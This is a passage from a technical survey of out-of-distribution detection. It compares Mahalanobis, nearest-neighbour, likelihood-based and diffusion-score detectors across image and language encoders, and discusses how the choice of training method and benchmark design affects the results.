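before computing the class means, the covariance and the score. On NINCO, a set of photographs from classes outside ImageNet, this lowered SwinV2's FPR95 from 58.2% to 31.3%. Before normalisation, the detector failed on 10 of 17 kinds of simple synthetic image, meaning that it accepted at least 10% of them. Afterwards it failed on none.

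Normalisation improved results for 41 of 44 ImageNet networks. Two of the exceptions came from a training recipe that already produced vectors of consistent length. Janiak and colleagues generalise the method to $z/\|z\|^{\beta}$, where $\beta = 0$ leaves the vector unchanged and $\beta = 1$ is full normalisation. They choose $\beta$ for each network from the geometry of the reference data alone, and this typically did better than fixing $\beta$ at 0 or 1.

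The next table gives average FPR95 in per cent (lower is better). The first column is from Sun and colleagues, who used one network trained on CIFAR-10, and the second is from Müller and Hein. The OOD images differ between the columns.

| Score | One CIFAR-10 network | 44 ImageNet networks |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 57.7 | 52.7 |
| Energy | 38.0 | 53.0 |
| Class-wise Mahalanobis | 37.9 | 42.5 |
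| Class-wise Mahalanobis, normalised | not tested | 34.9 |
| Nearest neighbours | 29.2 | 48.9 |

On ImageNet, energy loses the large advantage over confidence that it had on CIFAR-10, and nearest neighbours fall behind Mahalanobis distance. Performance also varies widely between kinds of OOD image, which averages don't show. On the CIFAR-10 network, Mahalanobis distance let through only 9% of house numbers but 84% of photographs of places, compared with 28% and 48% for nearest neighbours. The ranking of the scores also depends on how the network was trained, so the bird group can't rely on someone else's comparison to choose a score.

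### Why a likelihood can point the wrong way

The group could instead model the pictures themselves. A generative model learns to produce new pictures like those in its training data, and many such models can also compute a likelihood, the probability density they assign to a given picture. The group could then flag pictures with a low likelihood.

Likelihoods can rank OOD inputs as more familiar than in-distribution ones. Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, list results for a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step. With CIFAR-10 as the reference data and house numbers as the OOD data, the model's likelihoods had an AUROC of 0.091, which means that in about 91% of pairs of one image from each dataset, they ranked the house number as more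 familiar. With the datasets swapped, the AUROC was 0.990.

One reason is that the most probable point need not resemble a typical sample. In a 1,000-dimensional Gaussian with a variance of 1 in each dimension, the density at the centre is about $e^{500}$ times as high as at a typical sample. But there is so little volume near the centre that nearly all samples lie in a thin shell at a distance of about $\sqrt{1000} \approx 32$ from it. Similarly, a plain grey picture may have a higher likelihood than any real photograph without being typical of photographs.

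Keshtmand, Santos-Rodriguez and Lawry (2022), in *Understanding the properties and limitations of contrastive learning for Out-of-Distribution detection*, also note that generative models give high likelihoods to inputs that compress well and share general statistics with the training data. Images of house numbers are mostly smooth patches of colour, so they compress well, which would explain why the ranking goes wrong in only one direction.

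A typicality test flags an image if its likelihood is unusually high or low. In Barkley and colleagues' table, such a test reached an AUROC of 0.870 for house numbers but only 0.548 for CIFAR-100, so it hardly helped with images that resemble the reference data.

Mahalanobis distance has this problem too. Apart from constants, it is the negative log-likelihood of a Gaussian fitted to the representations, so a vector near the centre counts as familiar even if no reference picture has a representation there. It works better in practice because a good encoder tends to place unfamiliar pictures further from the centre.

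### Rotation prediction

All of these scores depend on what the representation contains. No formula could have separated the dogs from the cats in Li and colleagues' experiment, because the network gave both nearly the same representations. A self-supervised task can reward a network for keeping detail that isn't needed to predict the labels.

In *Using Self-Supervised Learning Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2019) tested this idea by rotating each image by 0°, 90°, 180° or 270° and training a network to predict the angle. A network may be able to recognise a zebra from its stripes alone, but it has to represent the zebra's shape to tell whether the animal is upside down.

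In their first experiment, a CIFAR-10 classifier had a second output that predicted the angle. The OOD score combined the usual uncertainty about the class with the error in the predicted angle, on the assumption that the network predicts angles less well for unfamiliar objects. Its AUROC averaged 0.962 over eight OOD datasets, compared with 0.914 for an ordinary classifier's confidence. The gain was largest for textures (0.879 to 0.974) and smaller for CIFAR-100 (0.872 to 0.909), whose images most resemble the reference data. The two methods differ in both training and score, so the comparison doesn't show how much the representation itself improved.

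The second experiment took one CIFAR-10 class, such as birds, as the reference data and used no other class labels. Images of the other nine classes were OOD. The network predicted each image's rotation and small horizontal and vertical shifts, and the detector added up the probabilities it gave to the right answers. A low total indicated an unfamiliar image. The average AUROC was 0.901, compared with 0.873 for a supervised network trained to separate the class from a large collection of other images. For birds the figures were 0.873 and 0.786. The supervised network scored higher on frogs and on aeroplanes, where it led by ten points.

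On 30 ImageNet classes, treated one at a time in the same way, the supervised network reached 0.561 and rotation prediction alone reached 0.653. Adding shifts, changes of size and a design that compares distant parts of the image raised the latter to 0.857. How well such a method works depends on whether the task suits the images. Rotation would be a poor task for a camera that points at the sky, because a bird photographed from directly below has no obvious right way up.

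### Contrastive learning: CSI, SSD and their limits

In 2020 Tack, Mo and colleagues combined rotation with contrastive learning in a method called CSI. Unlike SimCLR, CSI treats strongly altered copies of an image, such as rotated ones, as different images and pushes their representations apart. In 2021 Sehwag, Chiang and Mittal published SSD, a simpler method that trains an encoder with a contrastive loss and computes Mahalanobis distances between normalised representations. SSD+, a version that uses labels, treats all images of one class as matching views.

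Sun and colleagues compared these methods on CIFAR-10 and found an average FPR95 of 24.2% for CSI and 16.5% for SSD+. Using nearest neighbours on the SSD+ network lowered it to 11.1%, compared with 29.2% for nearest neighbours on an ordinary classifier. Contrastive training therefore helped a lot, but the two best results came from a network trained with labels, so they aren't evidence for learning without labels.

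Keshtmand and colleagues tested the effect of labels directly. They trained three networks of the same design on each dataset: an ordinary classifier, a contrastive encoder without labels and a contrastive encoder with labels. They then scored inputs with a class-wise Mahalanobis distance, which used a separate covariance matrix for each class, and a kernel density estimate, which needs no labels and is high where many reference vectors are nearby. The table gives AUROC.

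| Reference data and OOD data | Score | Classifier | Contrastive, no labels | Contrastive, labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, house numbers | Mahalanobis | 0.891 | 0.908 | 0.950 |
| | Kernel density | 0.950 | 0.574 | 0.962 |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | Mahalanobis | 0.875 | 0.784 | 0.902 |
| | Kernel density | 0.883 | 0.576 | 0.882 |
| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | Mahalanobis | 0.731 | 0.614 | 0.746 |
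| | Kernel density | 0.726 | 0.569 | 0.736 |

With Mahalanobis distance, the encoder trained without labels beat the classifier on house numbers but did much worse when the OOD images resembled the reference data. With the label-free score, that encoder was barely better than chance in every case.

The encoder kept more detail than the other two networks, as expected from the argument for self-supervision. Its representations varied strongly in more directions. But its classes were also less distinct from the dataset as a whole, and much of the extra variation was probably common to familiar and unfamiliar images. For the bird group, an encoder that records the background, light and pose of every animal may keep the difference between a bat and a swift but make it hard to detect among all the other variation.

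Two features of the experiment limit this conclusion. Each encoder learned from at most tens of thousands of small images, far fewer than a downloaded encoder learns from. Keshtmand and colleagues also didn't try label-free Mahalanobis distance, which gives less weight to directions with high variance and might have worked better.

### Fine-tuning for near-OOD detection

Larger pretrained networks made near-OOD detection much more accurate. In *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) fine-tuned all the weights of vision transformers on CIFAR-100 after pretraining on ImageNet-21k, a labelled collection with about 21,000 classes. With CIFAR-10 as the OOD data, class-wise Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of 0.955 with one transformer and 0.962 with another, compared with about 0.85 for the best earlier result. Using confidence alone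 as the score gave 0.92.

They also fine-tuned a DINO encoder, which had been pretrained without labels, and it reached 0.888. A transformer pretrained with labels reached 0.931, even though they stopped its fine-tuning early so that its accuracy roughly matched the DINO encoder's. Pretraining without labels was enough to beat earlier methods, but using labels added about four points.

Fine-tuning mattered because it gathered each class into a tight cluster. Before fine-tuning, the transformer already separated the classes well, but in the examples Fort and colleagues plotted, its Mahalanobis scores didn't separate familiar from unfamiliar images.

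The gain was even larger with a few examples of the unfamiliar classes. With ten labelled images of each CIFAR-10 class, a small classifier reached an AUROC of 0.995 on the fine-tuned representations, compared with 0.957 on the original ones. If bats are the bird group's main worry, labelling ten pictures of bats may help more than changing the score, though it may not help with squirrels. CLIP, which compares images with text, needed no example images. Adding the names of the ten unfamiliar classes to its list of possible labels raised the AUROC from 0.695 to 0.947.

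### Frozen encoders without labels

Barkley and colleagues asked whether newer encoders still need fine-tuning or labels for this task. They froze a range of image and language encoders and fitted two detectors to unlabelled reference data. The first is label-free Mahalanobis distance with $\lambda = 0.0001$, which they call global because it uses one mean and one covariance for all the data.

The second detector, ReSCOPED, is local, as it measures the shape of the distribution around the new input. It trains a small diffusion model, with about 8 million weights, to remove noise from representations. Such a model provides an estimate of $s(z) = \nabla \log p(z)$, the direction in which the log density of slightly noisy representations rises fastest. The detector then computes

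$$T(z) = \frac{\|s(z)\|^2}{-\mathrm{tr}\,\nabla s(z)}$$

The numerator measures how steep the log density is at $z$, and the denominator measures how sharply it curves. For a standard Gaussian in $d$ dimensions, $s(z) = -z$ and the denominator is $d$, so $T(z) = \|z\|^2/d$. Typical samples have $\|z\|^2 \approx d$, so $T \approx 1$. $T = 0$ at the centre, where the likelihood is highest, so the detector can flag a point there as unusual. For real data the typical value may not be 1, so ReSCOPED records how $T$ is distributed over the reference data and flags inputs whose $T$ is rare.

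Barkley and colleagues chose the noise level by separating house numbers from photographs of faces, then kept it for every other test. Performance was near its best over a broad range of noise levels for both images and text.

The table gives AUROC for three sizes of encoder. The image rows use the small, base and large versions of DINOv3, and the text rows use Qwen3 language models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights. ImageNet-200 contains 200 of the ImageNet classes, and SSB-hard and NINCO are sets of OOD photographs that are hard to tell from ImageNet. CLINC150 consists of requests to a digital assistant, and its OOD data are requests outside the assistant's supported topics. In SST, the reference data are sentences from film reviews and the OOD data are texts from other sources.

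| Test | Detector | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | Mahalanobis | 0.864 | 0.923 | 0.970 |
| | ReSCOPED | 0.864 | 0.919 | 0.969 |
| ImageNet-200, SSB-hard | Mahalanobis | 0.714 | 0.795 | 0.865 |
| | ReSCOPED | 0.617 | 0.829 | 0.855 |
| ImageNet-200, NINCO | Mahalanobis | 0.700 | 0.800 | 0.908 |
| | ReSCOPED | 0.612 | 0.838 | 0.910 |
| CLINC150 | Mahalanobis | 0.856 | 0.867 | 0.903 |
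| | ReSCOPED | 0.856 | 0.861 | 0.900 |
| SST | Mahalanobis | 0.939 | 0.934 | 0.951 |
| | ReSCOPED | 0.764 | 0.876 | 0.949 |

The largest encoder gave the best result in every row. The improvement was greatest on ImageNet-200, where Mahalanobis distance went from an average of 0.707 to 0.887 and ReSCOPED from 0.614 to 0.882.

Barkley and colleagues also conclude that the choice of detector matters less as encoders grow. The average gap between the two detectors they compared shrank from 0.093 to 0.037 and then 0.005 on ImageNet-200, and from 0.175 to 0.002 on SST. On CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 and on CLINC150, the gap never exceeded 0.006, so it had little room to shrink. The conclusion therefore rests mainly on two reference datasets and only two detectors. For the bird group, it suggests that with a large encoder, a mean and a covariance matrix may do as well as a diffusion model.

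A newer or larger encoder doesn't always improve OOD detection. On SST, Mahalanobis distance did better with BERT, a much older and smaller language model, than with the largest Qwen3 (0.965 against 0.951). With CIFAR-10 as the reference data and house numbers as the OOD data, its AUROC fell slightly as DINOv3 grew, from 0.997 to 0.983. DINOv2 also separated CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 better than a DINOv3 encoder of the same size (0.952 against 0.923). The pretraining data may also contain many of the supposedly unfamiliar classes.

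Barkley and colleagues present their results as a challenge to the claim, which they attribute to Fort and colleagues, that full supervised fine-tuning is important for strong near-OOD detection. With CIFAR-100 as the reference data and CIFAR-10 as the OOD data, ReSCOPED on the large frozen DINOv3 scored 0.943, slightly below the fine-tuned transformers (0.955 and 0.962) and well above the fine-tuned DINO encoder from 2021 (0.888).

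The two papers conflict less than this suggests. Fort and colleagues showed that fine-tuning helped the encoders of the time, but didn't claim that detection was impossible without it. The newer result shows that a frozen encoder can come close without any labels from the reference data. But DINOv3 was pretrained on far more data than the older encoders, and the comparison doesn't include a fine-tuned DINOv3, so fine-tuning might still improve detection. A group that has few labels, or needs to keep its encoder unchanged for other uses, now has a good alternative to fine-tuning.

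### Checking a request before a language model answers

The same detectors can screen requests to a frozen language model. Before it produces the first word of an answer, the model processes the whole request, a stage called prefill, and computes a vector called a hidden state for each token (a word or part of a word). Barkley and colleagues average these vectors into one representation (2,560 numbers for the largest Qwen3 model) and compute its OOD score. If the score is above a threshold, the system can refuse the request or pass it to another system without computing an answer.

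The check takes little extra compute because it uses hidden states the model has already produced. ReSCOPED added about 5.4 milliseconds on a single graphics card, and its diffusion model took two minutes to train. Mahalanobis distance did about as well with this model and doesn't need a diffusion model.

The detector can also score a request as it comes in, by averaging the hidden states of the tokens received so far. Barkley and colleagues show this for one familiar and one unfamiliar request from CLINC150, using a threshold that 99% of familiar requests score below. Scores after the first few tokens were unstable because the detector had learned from complete requests. As more tokens arrived, the familiar request's score dropped below the threshold, while the unfamiliar one's stayed above it for most of the request. A system that acted on the first few tokens could therefore reject a familiar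 request.

Two requests are too few to estimate how often the check would be wrong in use. Even with complete requests, the AUROC of 0.900 on CLINC150 means the check would rank about one in ten pairs of familiar and unfamiliar requests in the wrong order. The check is meant to detect unfamiliar requests rather than wrong answers, so it can't replace the probes that predict a language model's errors.

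## Whether a better classifier is a better detector

If the classifier that names birds most accurately were also the best at detecting bats, the bird group could choose a classifier by accuracy alone, without testing it on pictures of bats. Two large comparisons support this shortcut, but a later experiment suggests that whether it works depends on how the classifier gained its accuracy.

### Evidence that accuracy and detection rise together

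Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, trained small networks on some of the classes in a dataset and tested whether they could pick out images of the other classes. Across the standard benchmarks, accuracy on the familiar classes had a correlation of 0.95 with AUROC for detecting the new ones. They also tested larger ImageNet networks on two sets of 1,000 new classes. The correlation was 0.88 for classes that resemble those in ImageNet and 0.63 for classes that don't. Among ResNets alone, which differ mainly in depth, it was at least 0.99 on both sets.

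Longer training, stronger augmentation and label smoothing made a plain classifier more accurate. With its highest logit as the detection score, this classifier beat the best specialised methods on four of six benchmarks.

Their explanation relies on calibration. The usual training loss is a proper scoring rule, so a classifier that minimised it on unlimited data would be perfectly calibrated. A more accurate classifier should be closer to this ideal and have low confidence where it is likely to be wrong. It is always wrong about a new class, so its confidence should be low there too.

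Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet*, tested 525 ImageNet classifiers on new classes from ImageNet-21k. For each classifier, they sorted the new classes by its average confidence on images of each class, and built 11 tests from the easiest classes to the hardest. The hardest classes therefore differ between classifiers, though a few are hard for nearly all of them. Every classifier labelled more than half the pictures of viceroy butterflies as monarchs, which look almost the same.

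Galil and colleagues found that accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.65 with OOD detection performance. Among the most accurate fifth of the classifiers, the correlation fell to between 0.34 and 0.43. Within that fifth, detection performance correlated more strongly, at 0.54 to 0.77, with how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones on in-distribution images. A group choosing between several strong classifiers can measure this separation without any OOD images. But they also used confidence as the OOD score, so the result may not carry over to detectors that use distances.

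Pretraining can also inflate these results. Galil and colleagues found that pretraining on ImageNet-21k improved detection, but their new classes also come from ImageNet-21k, so the pretrained networks had probably already learned from images of those classes. Vaze and colleagues give the same warning about a vision transformer that did not fit their trend.

### How higher accuracy could harm detection

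A classifier can gain accuracy by learning to ignore differences that don't matter for its labels. Suppose the outline of a wing varies so much with a bird's pose that it doesn't help tell forty species apart. Training the network to ignore outlines would remove a source of error. But the outline may be the clearest difference between a bat and a swift, so the network would be worse at detecting that a bat is out-of-distribution.

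Comparing many architectures is a poor way to find out how often this happens. A larger network may be better at both classification and detection because it has more capacity, which could hide any harm done by its training method.

### Fifty-six versions of one network

Krumpl and colleagues therefore kept the architecture and training data fixed and varied the training method. All 56 of their networks were ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet. They tested each network with 21 detectors on eight OOD datasets, which ranged from photographs of objects similar to those in ImageNet to handwritten digits and artificial patterns.

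Detection improved as accuracy rose to 76.19%, the accuracy of the original ResNet-50, with a rank correlation of 0.38. Above that level, detection declined slightly as accuracy rose, with a correlation of −0.082. Over the whole range the correlation was 0.04, so accuracy alone was a very poor predictor of detection.

The rise comes mostly from networks trained adversarially, on images altered slightly to cause mistakes. Strong adversarial training harmed both accuracy and detection, so the rise is weak evidence that improving an ordinary classifier also improves detection. The table shows some of the networks, with AUROC averaged over all detectors and OOD datasets. All numbers are percentages.

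| Training method | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest adversarial training | 54.55 | 13.28 | 70.62 |
| Same procedure without altered images | 75.90 | 3.50 | 88.90 |
| AugMix | 77.63 | 1.88 | 89.72 |
| MixUp | 77.55 | 20.40 | 84.13 |
| CutMix | 78.62 | 18.79 | 79.65 |
| timm C1 | 79.78 | 22.05 | 83.05 |
| timm D | 79.95 | 2.97 | 83.47 |
| TorchVision 2 | 80.92 | 41.27 | 74.33 |

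AugMix and MixUp gave almost the same accuracy, but their AUROCs differed by more than five points. MixUp trains on blends of two images with blended labels, while CutMix pastes part of one image into another and mixes the labels in proportion. TorchVision 2 uses MixUp and CutMix, along with label smoothing and other techniques.

Krumpl and colleagues found that MixUp, CutMix and TorchVision 2 compressed the representations. The vectors became shorter and varied less, and the share of near-zero entries rose more than a hundredfold with TorchVision 2. The highest logits of familiar and unfamiliar images also overlapped more. On iNaturalist's plant and animal photographs, a detector based on the highest logit had an FPR95 of 30.6% with the original network, 57.7% with MixUp, 70.9% with CutMix and 77.5% with TorchVision 2.

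This is consistent with the idea that training for accuracy can discard information needed for detection, but it isn't a direct test. Compression could make a particular detection score fail even if the information remains in the representation. AugMix, which blends several altered copies of one image, also trains a network to ignore alterations, yet its detection remained good. The harm to detection may therefore depend on what the network learns to ignore.

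The results don't necessarily conflict with Vaze and colleagues' near-perfect correlation among ResNets. Making a network deeper may improve both classification and detection, while some ways of training a network of fixed size improve only one. Vaze and colleagues did improve detection with better training, but they used a much smaller network, which may have had more to gain.

### Contrastive encoders in the same test

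Seven of the networks resemble the bird group's setup, with a self-supervised or contrastive encoder and a classification layer trained with labels. None of them beat the ordinary training in the second row of the table.

| Encoder | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| SimCLRv2 | 74.96 | 87.99 |
| DINO | 75.32 | 87.46 |
| MoCo v3, 1,000 epochs | 74.62 | 85.58 |
| MoCo v3, 300 epochs | 72.84 | 85.34 |
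| MoCo v3, 100 epochs | 68.99 | 84.11 |
| SwAV | 75.33 | 84.07 |
| SupCon | 77.37 | 79.02 |

Training MoCo v3 for longer raised accuracy by more than five points but AUROC by only 1.5. SupCon, the only contrastive method here that uses labels during pretraining, had the highest accuracy and the lowest AUROC.

SupCon's result looks surprising next to Keshtmand and colleagues' experiments, in which contrastive training with labels gave some of the best detection. Those experiments used small images and two detectors, whereas Krumpl and colleagues average over 21 detectors, many of them designed for ordinary classifiers. The group can't judge from that average how well an encoder would do with the detector that suits it best.

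### Why the detector has to suit the network

Krumpl and colleagues used an analysis of variance to estimate how much each factor in the experiment contributed to the large variation in AUROC.

| Source of variation | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Type of OOD data | 34.22% |
| Pairing of network and detector | 21.05% |
| Network | 9.69% |
| Detector | 7.08% |
| Pairing of detector and OOD data | 5.30% |
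| Pairing of network and OOD data | 3.39% |
| Combination of all three | 8.66% |
| Unexplained | 10.62% |

The share for the pairing of network and detector is what remains after accounting for how good each is on average. It is larger than the network's share and the detector's share combined. It rises to about a third when the near-OOD datasets, on which most detectors perform poorly, are excluded.

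ReAct's performance depends on how the network was trained. It clips unusually high activations before computing its score, which works because unfamiliar images produce more variable activations than familiar ones in ordinarily trained networks. This pattern changes under the TorchVision 2 training recipe, and ReAct's FPR95 on iNaturalist rose from 16.8% with the original ResNet-50 to 88.6%. Detectors that use distances or broader statistics of the representation were more stable. For heavily regularised networks, Krumpl and colleagues recommend detectors such as nearest neighbours and relative Mahalanobis distance.

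All of these figures come from one architecture. Krumpl and colleagues also tested four vision transformers of the same size, again trained only on ImageNet. The transformers were more accurate than the ResNets but no better at detection, and distance-based detectors were again more stable than those that reshape activations. These results show that higher accuracy needn't bring better detection in a transformer, but four networks are too few to establish that detection rises and then falls as accuracy increases.

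### Detecting errors and detecting new classes

Krumpl and colleagues tested whether detectors recognise unfamiliar images or only images that are hard to classify. They divided the familiar images into those the classifier got right and those it got wrong, then compared each group with the OOD images. The table gives AUROC in per cent for three detectors. GRAM checks correlations between features, at layers throughout the network, against those in the reference data.

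| Comparison | Confidence | Nearest neighbours | GRAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right against wrong answers | 84.75 | 63.15 | 50.03 |
| Right answers against OOD images | 90.72 | 89.13 | 89.67 |
| Wrong answers against OOD images | 67.70 | 83.96 | 89.66 |

The first row measures failure detection on familiar images. Confidence does this well, but it often gives a misclassified familiar image a score like that of an OOD image. GRAM finds errors no better than chance, but it separates OOD images from familiar ones equally well whether or not the familiar ones were classified correctly. A group using GRAM would catch many bats, but it would need confidence as a second score to find the clear images of pigeons that the classifier had labelled as crows.

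The same split shows one way that accuracy can raise AUROC without any better recognition of unfamiliar images. If $a$ is the classifier's accuracy on familiar images, the overall AUROC is

$$A = a\,A_{\text{right}} + (1-a)\,A_{\text{wrong}}$$

because a randomly chosen familiar image is one the classifier gets right with probability $a$. Suppose accuracy rises from 76% to 81% while the figures in the table stay the same. The AUROC for confidence then rises from 85.2% to 86.3%, simply because there are fewer misread images to confuse with OOD ones. For nearest neighbours the gain is about 0.3 points, and for GRAM it is practically zero. Studies that use confidence as their only score are therefore more likely to find that accuracy helps detection.

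This effect can't explain the whole pattern, because $A_{\text{right}}$ and $A_{\text{wrong}}$ also change with training. In Krumpl and colleagues' experiment, both rose and then fell as accuracy increased, and the rank correlation between them was 0.87. Most detectors therefore do more than find errors, even if errors make their task harder.

### Should a detector flag the blurred pigeon?

Yang and colleagues introduced full-spectrum OOD detection in 2022. The test set contains ordinary familiar images, familiar classes under covariate shift, near-OOD images and far-OOD images. The detector should accept the first two groups and flag the others. If it flags a pigeon photographed through a wet lens, that is a false alarm, even when the classifier names the pigeon correctly. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a widely used benchmark, includes a full-spectrum test based on the same principle.

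The argument for this rule is that a classifier is meant to generalise, and a detector that rejects every unusual example of a familiar class makes that ability useless. One of Yang and colleagues' benchmarks applies the rule to a network trained to recognise COVID-19 in chest X-rays from a single source. The detector should accept chest X-rays from other hospitals but flag CT scans and X-rays of bones. If it flagged every image from a new machine, the system could hardly be used outside the hospitals that supplied its training data.

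Many current detectors would fail this test. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) shows that they can't detect most images from new classes without flagging many familiar objects in unfamiliar styles. They were better at detecting artistic renditions of ImageNet classes than images from new classes, even when both kinds of image were about equally similar to the reference data. After a modest covariate shift, two detectors ranked familiar input as more familiar than only about 61% of the new-class images, although the shift had changed neither the correct label nor the network's prediction.

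Yang and colleagues' remedy, SEM, tries to subtract the effect of style. It assumes that a representation $x$ consists of independent information about content, $x_s$, and about style, $x_n$, so that

$$\log p(x_s) = \log p(x) - \log p(x_n)$$

SEM estimates $p(x)$ from the network's final features. It estimates $p(x_n)$ from the means and standard deviations of first-layer features, which mostly reflect properties such as contrast and texture. A high SEM score indicates that the input's content is familiar.

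Suppose a blurred pigeon has a log probability of −2 for content and −10 for style, and a clear bat has −10 for content and −2 for style. Both total −12, so a detector based on $p(x)$ alone can't distinguish them. Subtracting the style term leaves −2 for the pigeon and −10 for the bat.

Yang and colleagues report that SEM clearly outperformed earlier detectors on their three benchmarks. However, subtracting the style term can give a misleading score if the final features already ignore blur. A blurred bat would then have the same $\log p(x)$ as a clear one, −12, and subtracting a style term of −10 would give it a score of −2, like a pigeon's.

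Suppose a classifier mistakes a blurred pigeon for a crow. In full-spectrum detection, flagging this image is still a false alarm, because pigeons are one of the classes the classifier was trained on. Jaeger and colleagues' criticism of OOD benchmarks implies that a detector should instead flag the model's errors, including this one. Under both views, the detector should accept the blurred pigeon if the classifier names it correctly.

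There is still an argument for flagging both correctly and incorrectly labelled pictures, because nobody knows in advance which labels are right. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* gives the example of a system used at night, when the classes are familiar but its performance is likely to suffer. If the bird classifier is right on 60% of blurred pictures, sending 1,000 of them to a volunteer means 600 unnecessary checks but catches all 400 errors. A score that ranked the errors above the correct labels would catch them with fewer checks. But confidence lost much of its ability to rank them this way on cloudy satellite images, and in such conditions a detector of the blur or cloud itself may be safer.

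Detecting errors is the right goal if the group only wants accurate winter counts, but it needs a detector for new classes if it also wants to record bats.

### Why good calibration doesn't guarantee detection

AUROC depends only on how a score ranks inputs, so a classifier can be perfectly calibrated and still fail at detection, or detect perfectly while being miscalibrated. Suppose it gives every picture of a bird a confidence of 0.9 and is right 90% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated on birds, but if it also gives every picture of a bat 0.9, its AUROC for detecting bats is 0.5, the same as chance. If it instead gave every bird 0.99 and every bat 0.98, its AUROC would be 1, even though it would be overconfident on birds.

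Vaze and colleagues' explanation has a gap, because calibration on the reference data constrains the average over birds but not the confidence a bat will receive. Requiring calibration on a mixture of birds and bats would not be enough either. Suppose a fifth of the pictures are bats, and every picture gets a confidence of 0.9. The classifier is right on 90% of the birds and none of the bats, so its overall accuracy is 72%. Lowering every confidence to 0.72 makes it perfectly calibrated on the mixture, but birds and bats still get the same confidence.

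In Krumpl and colleagues' experiment, the rank correlation between ECE and AUROC was only −0.17. This correlation came mainly from the adversarially trained networks, and there was little or no relationship within the other groups. The timm C1 and timm D networks have almost equal accuracies and AUROCs only 0.4 points apart, but their ECEs are 22.05% and 2.97%. Similarly, Vahidi and colleagues' sub-networks more than halved the ECE on CIFAR-10 but hardly improved near-OOD detection.

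### Which geometry suits Mahalanobis distance

The shape of the reference data in the representation space may predict detection more reliably than accuracy or calibration does. Janiak and colleagues looked for a predictor of this kind for detection with Mahalanobis distance. They also found accuracy unreliable, since a network more than ten points more accurate than another was often no better at detection. Their best predictor is the product of two properties of the reference data, so computing it requires no OOD images.

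The first property is local intrinsic dimensionality, the number of directions in which representations vary within a small neighbourhood. If the data locally fill $m$ dimensions, doubling the radius around a picture multiplies the number of neighbours by about $2^m$. With $r_j$ as the distance to the $j$-th nearest neighbour, the estimate for one picture is

$$m = -\left[\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log\frac{r_j}{r_k}\right]^{-1}$$

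Janiak and colleagues use $k = 50$ and average over the reference pictures.

The second property is how quickly the variance within classes falls from one direction to the next. It is measured by the slope $s$ of a straight line fitted to the logarithms of the within-class covariance matrix's eigenvalues, sorted from largest to smallest. A slope of −0.01 means that each direction has about 1% less variance than the one before. Over 768 directions, the variance falls by a factor of more than 2,000.

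Networks with a lower product $m|s|$ tended to have better detection for all three versions of Mahalanobis distance tested. Part of the reason is that the score divides by the variance in each direction. When the variances differ greatly, two ordinary birds at the same distance from their class mean can get very different scores, depending on the direction of their deviation. Familiar pictures then have a wide range of scores, which is more likely to overlap with the range for bats.

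The three versions also depend on different parts of the geometry. Relative Mahalanobis distance was most closely related to the spread within classes, while the label-free version was most closely related to the overall spread and the separation between classes. A network that suits one version may therefore not suit another. Krumpl and colleagues found a similar pattern across a wider range of detectors.

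The product is a statistical predictor, so making it smaller doesn't necessarily improve a given network. Janiak and colleagues also use it to choose the exponent $\beta$, which controls how strongly they normalise the length of each vector. As $\beta$ changes, the product typically rises and then falls. Their rule selects the peak, although a lower product is better when comparing networks. They acknowledge that the relationship across values of $\beta$ need not match the one across networks.

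The rule lowered average FPR95 across 12 networks to 35.3%, compared with 36.0% for full normalisation and 37.2% for none. FPR95 varied much more between networks, from about 25% to 46% with the same rule. The bird group's choice of encoder is therefore likely to matter more than adjusting the normalisation. The group can compute $m|s|$ for each candidate encoder from its labelled bird pictures, though a few thousand pictures will give only a rough estimate of the slope.

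## What detection benchmarks can and cannot show

The bird group can photograph bats, but it can't photograph everything else that might land on a feeder. The group will probably choose a detector based on published benchmarks, which test detectors on standard sets of images. A high score is useful to the group only if those images test the ability it needs.

### How a benchmark is built

A benchmark pairs an ID dataset with one or more OOD datasets that should share no classes with it. Researchers train a classifier on the ID training images, compute an OOD score for each ID test image and each OOD image, and report the AUROC or the FPR95.

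*OpenOOD v1.5* tries to standardise this procedure. Its main benchmark uses 45,000 images from the ImageNet validation set as ID test images. The near-OOD images come from SSB-hard and NINCO, and the far-OOD images come from a set of textures, iNaturalist, and a general collection called OpenImage-O. ImageNet's 1,000 classes are so varied that the team could not easily say which new classes are "near", so it put the datasets on which detectors did worst in the near-OOD group. Near-OOD detection is therefore harder by construction on this benchmark.

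Many detectors have settings, such as the number of neighbours $k$, and some earlier papers tuned them on the test images. OpenOOD sets aside 5,000 ID images and 1,763 OOD images for tuning. The tuning and test data aren't fully separate, because these OOD images come from OpenImage-O, which also supplies one of the test sets. The first version of OpenOOD had a worse fault, because the OOD images used to train some detectors had classes that overlapped with those in the test, so the task became ordinary classification.

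OpenOOD's leaderboard, *A standardized benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023), covers 40 methods and six image classification benchmarks, two of them full-spectrum. The team plans a second version with object detection, segmentation and language tasks.

### Familiar objects in the OOD images

Comparing lists of class names isn't enough to keep familiar classes out of an OOD set. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) inspected 400 random images from each of the OOD sets commonly used with ImageNet. Some classes overlapped by definition, such as "hayfield", which one set treats as new although "hay" is an ImageNet class. Other images contained an object from an ImageNet class by accident, such as a plane in a picture of the sky.

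One photograph shows a flying fox, a kind of bat, with oranges in the background. ImageNet has a class for oranges but none for flying foxes. A vision transformer recognised the oranges and accepted the image as in-distribution, which counted as an error. A weaker ResNet-50 predicted "squirrel monkey" with low confidence, so it rejected the image and was scored as correct.

Let $c$ be the share of an OOD set that contains familiar classes. If a detector treats these images like any other familiar image, then

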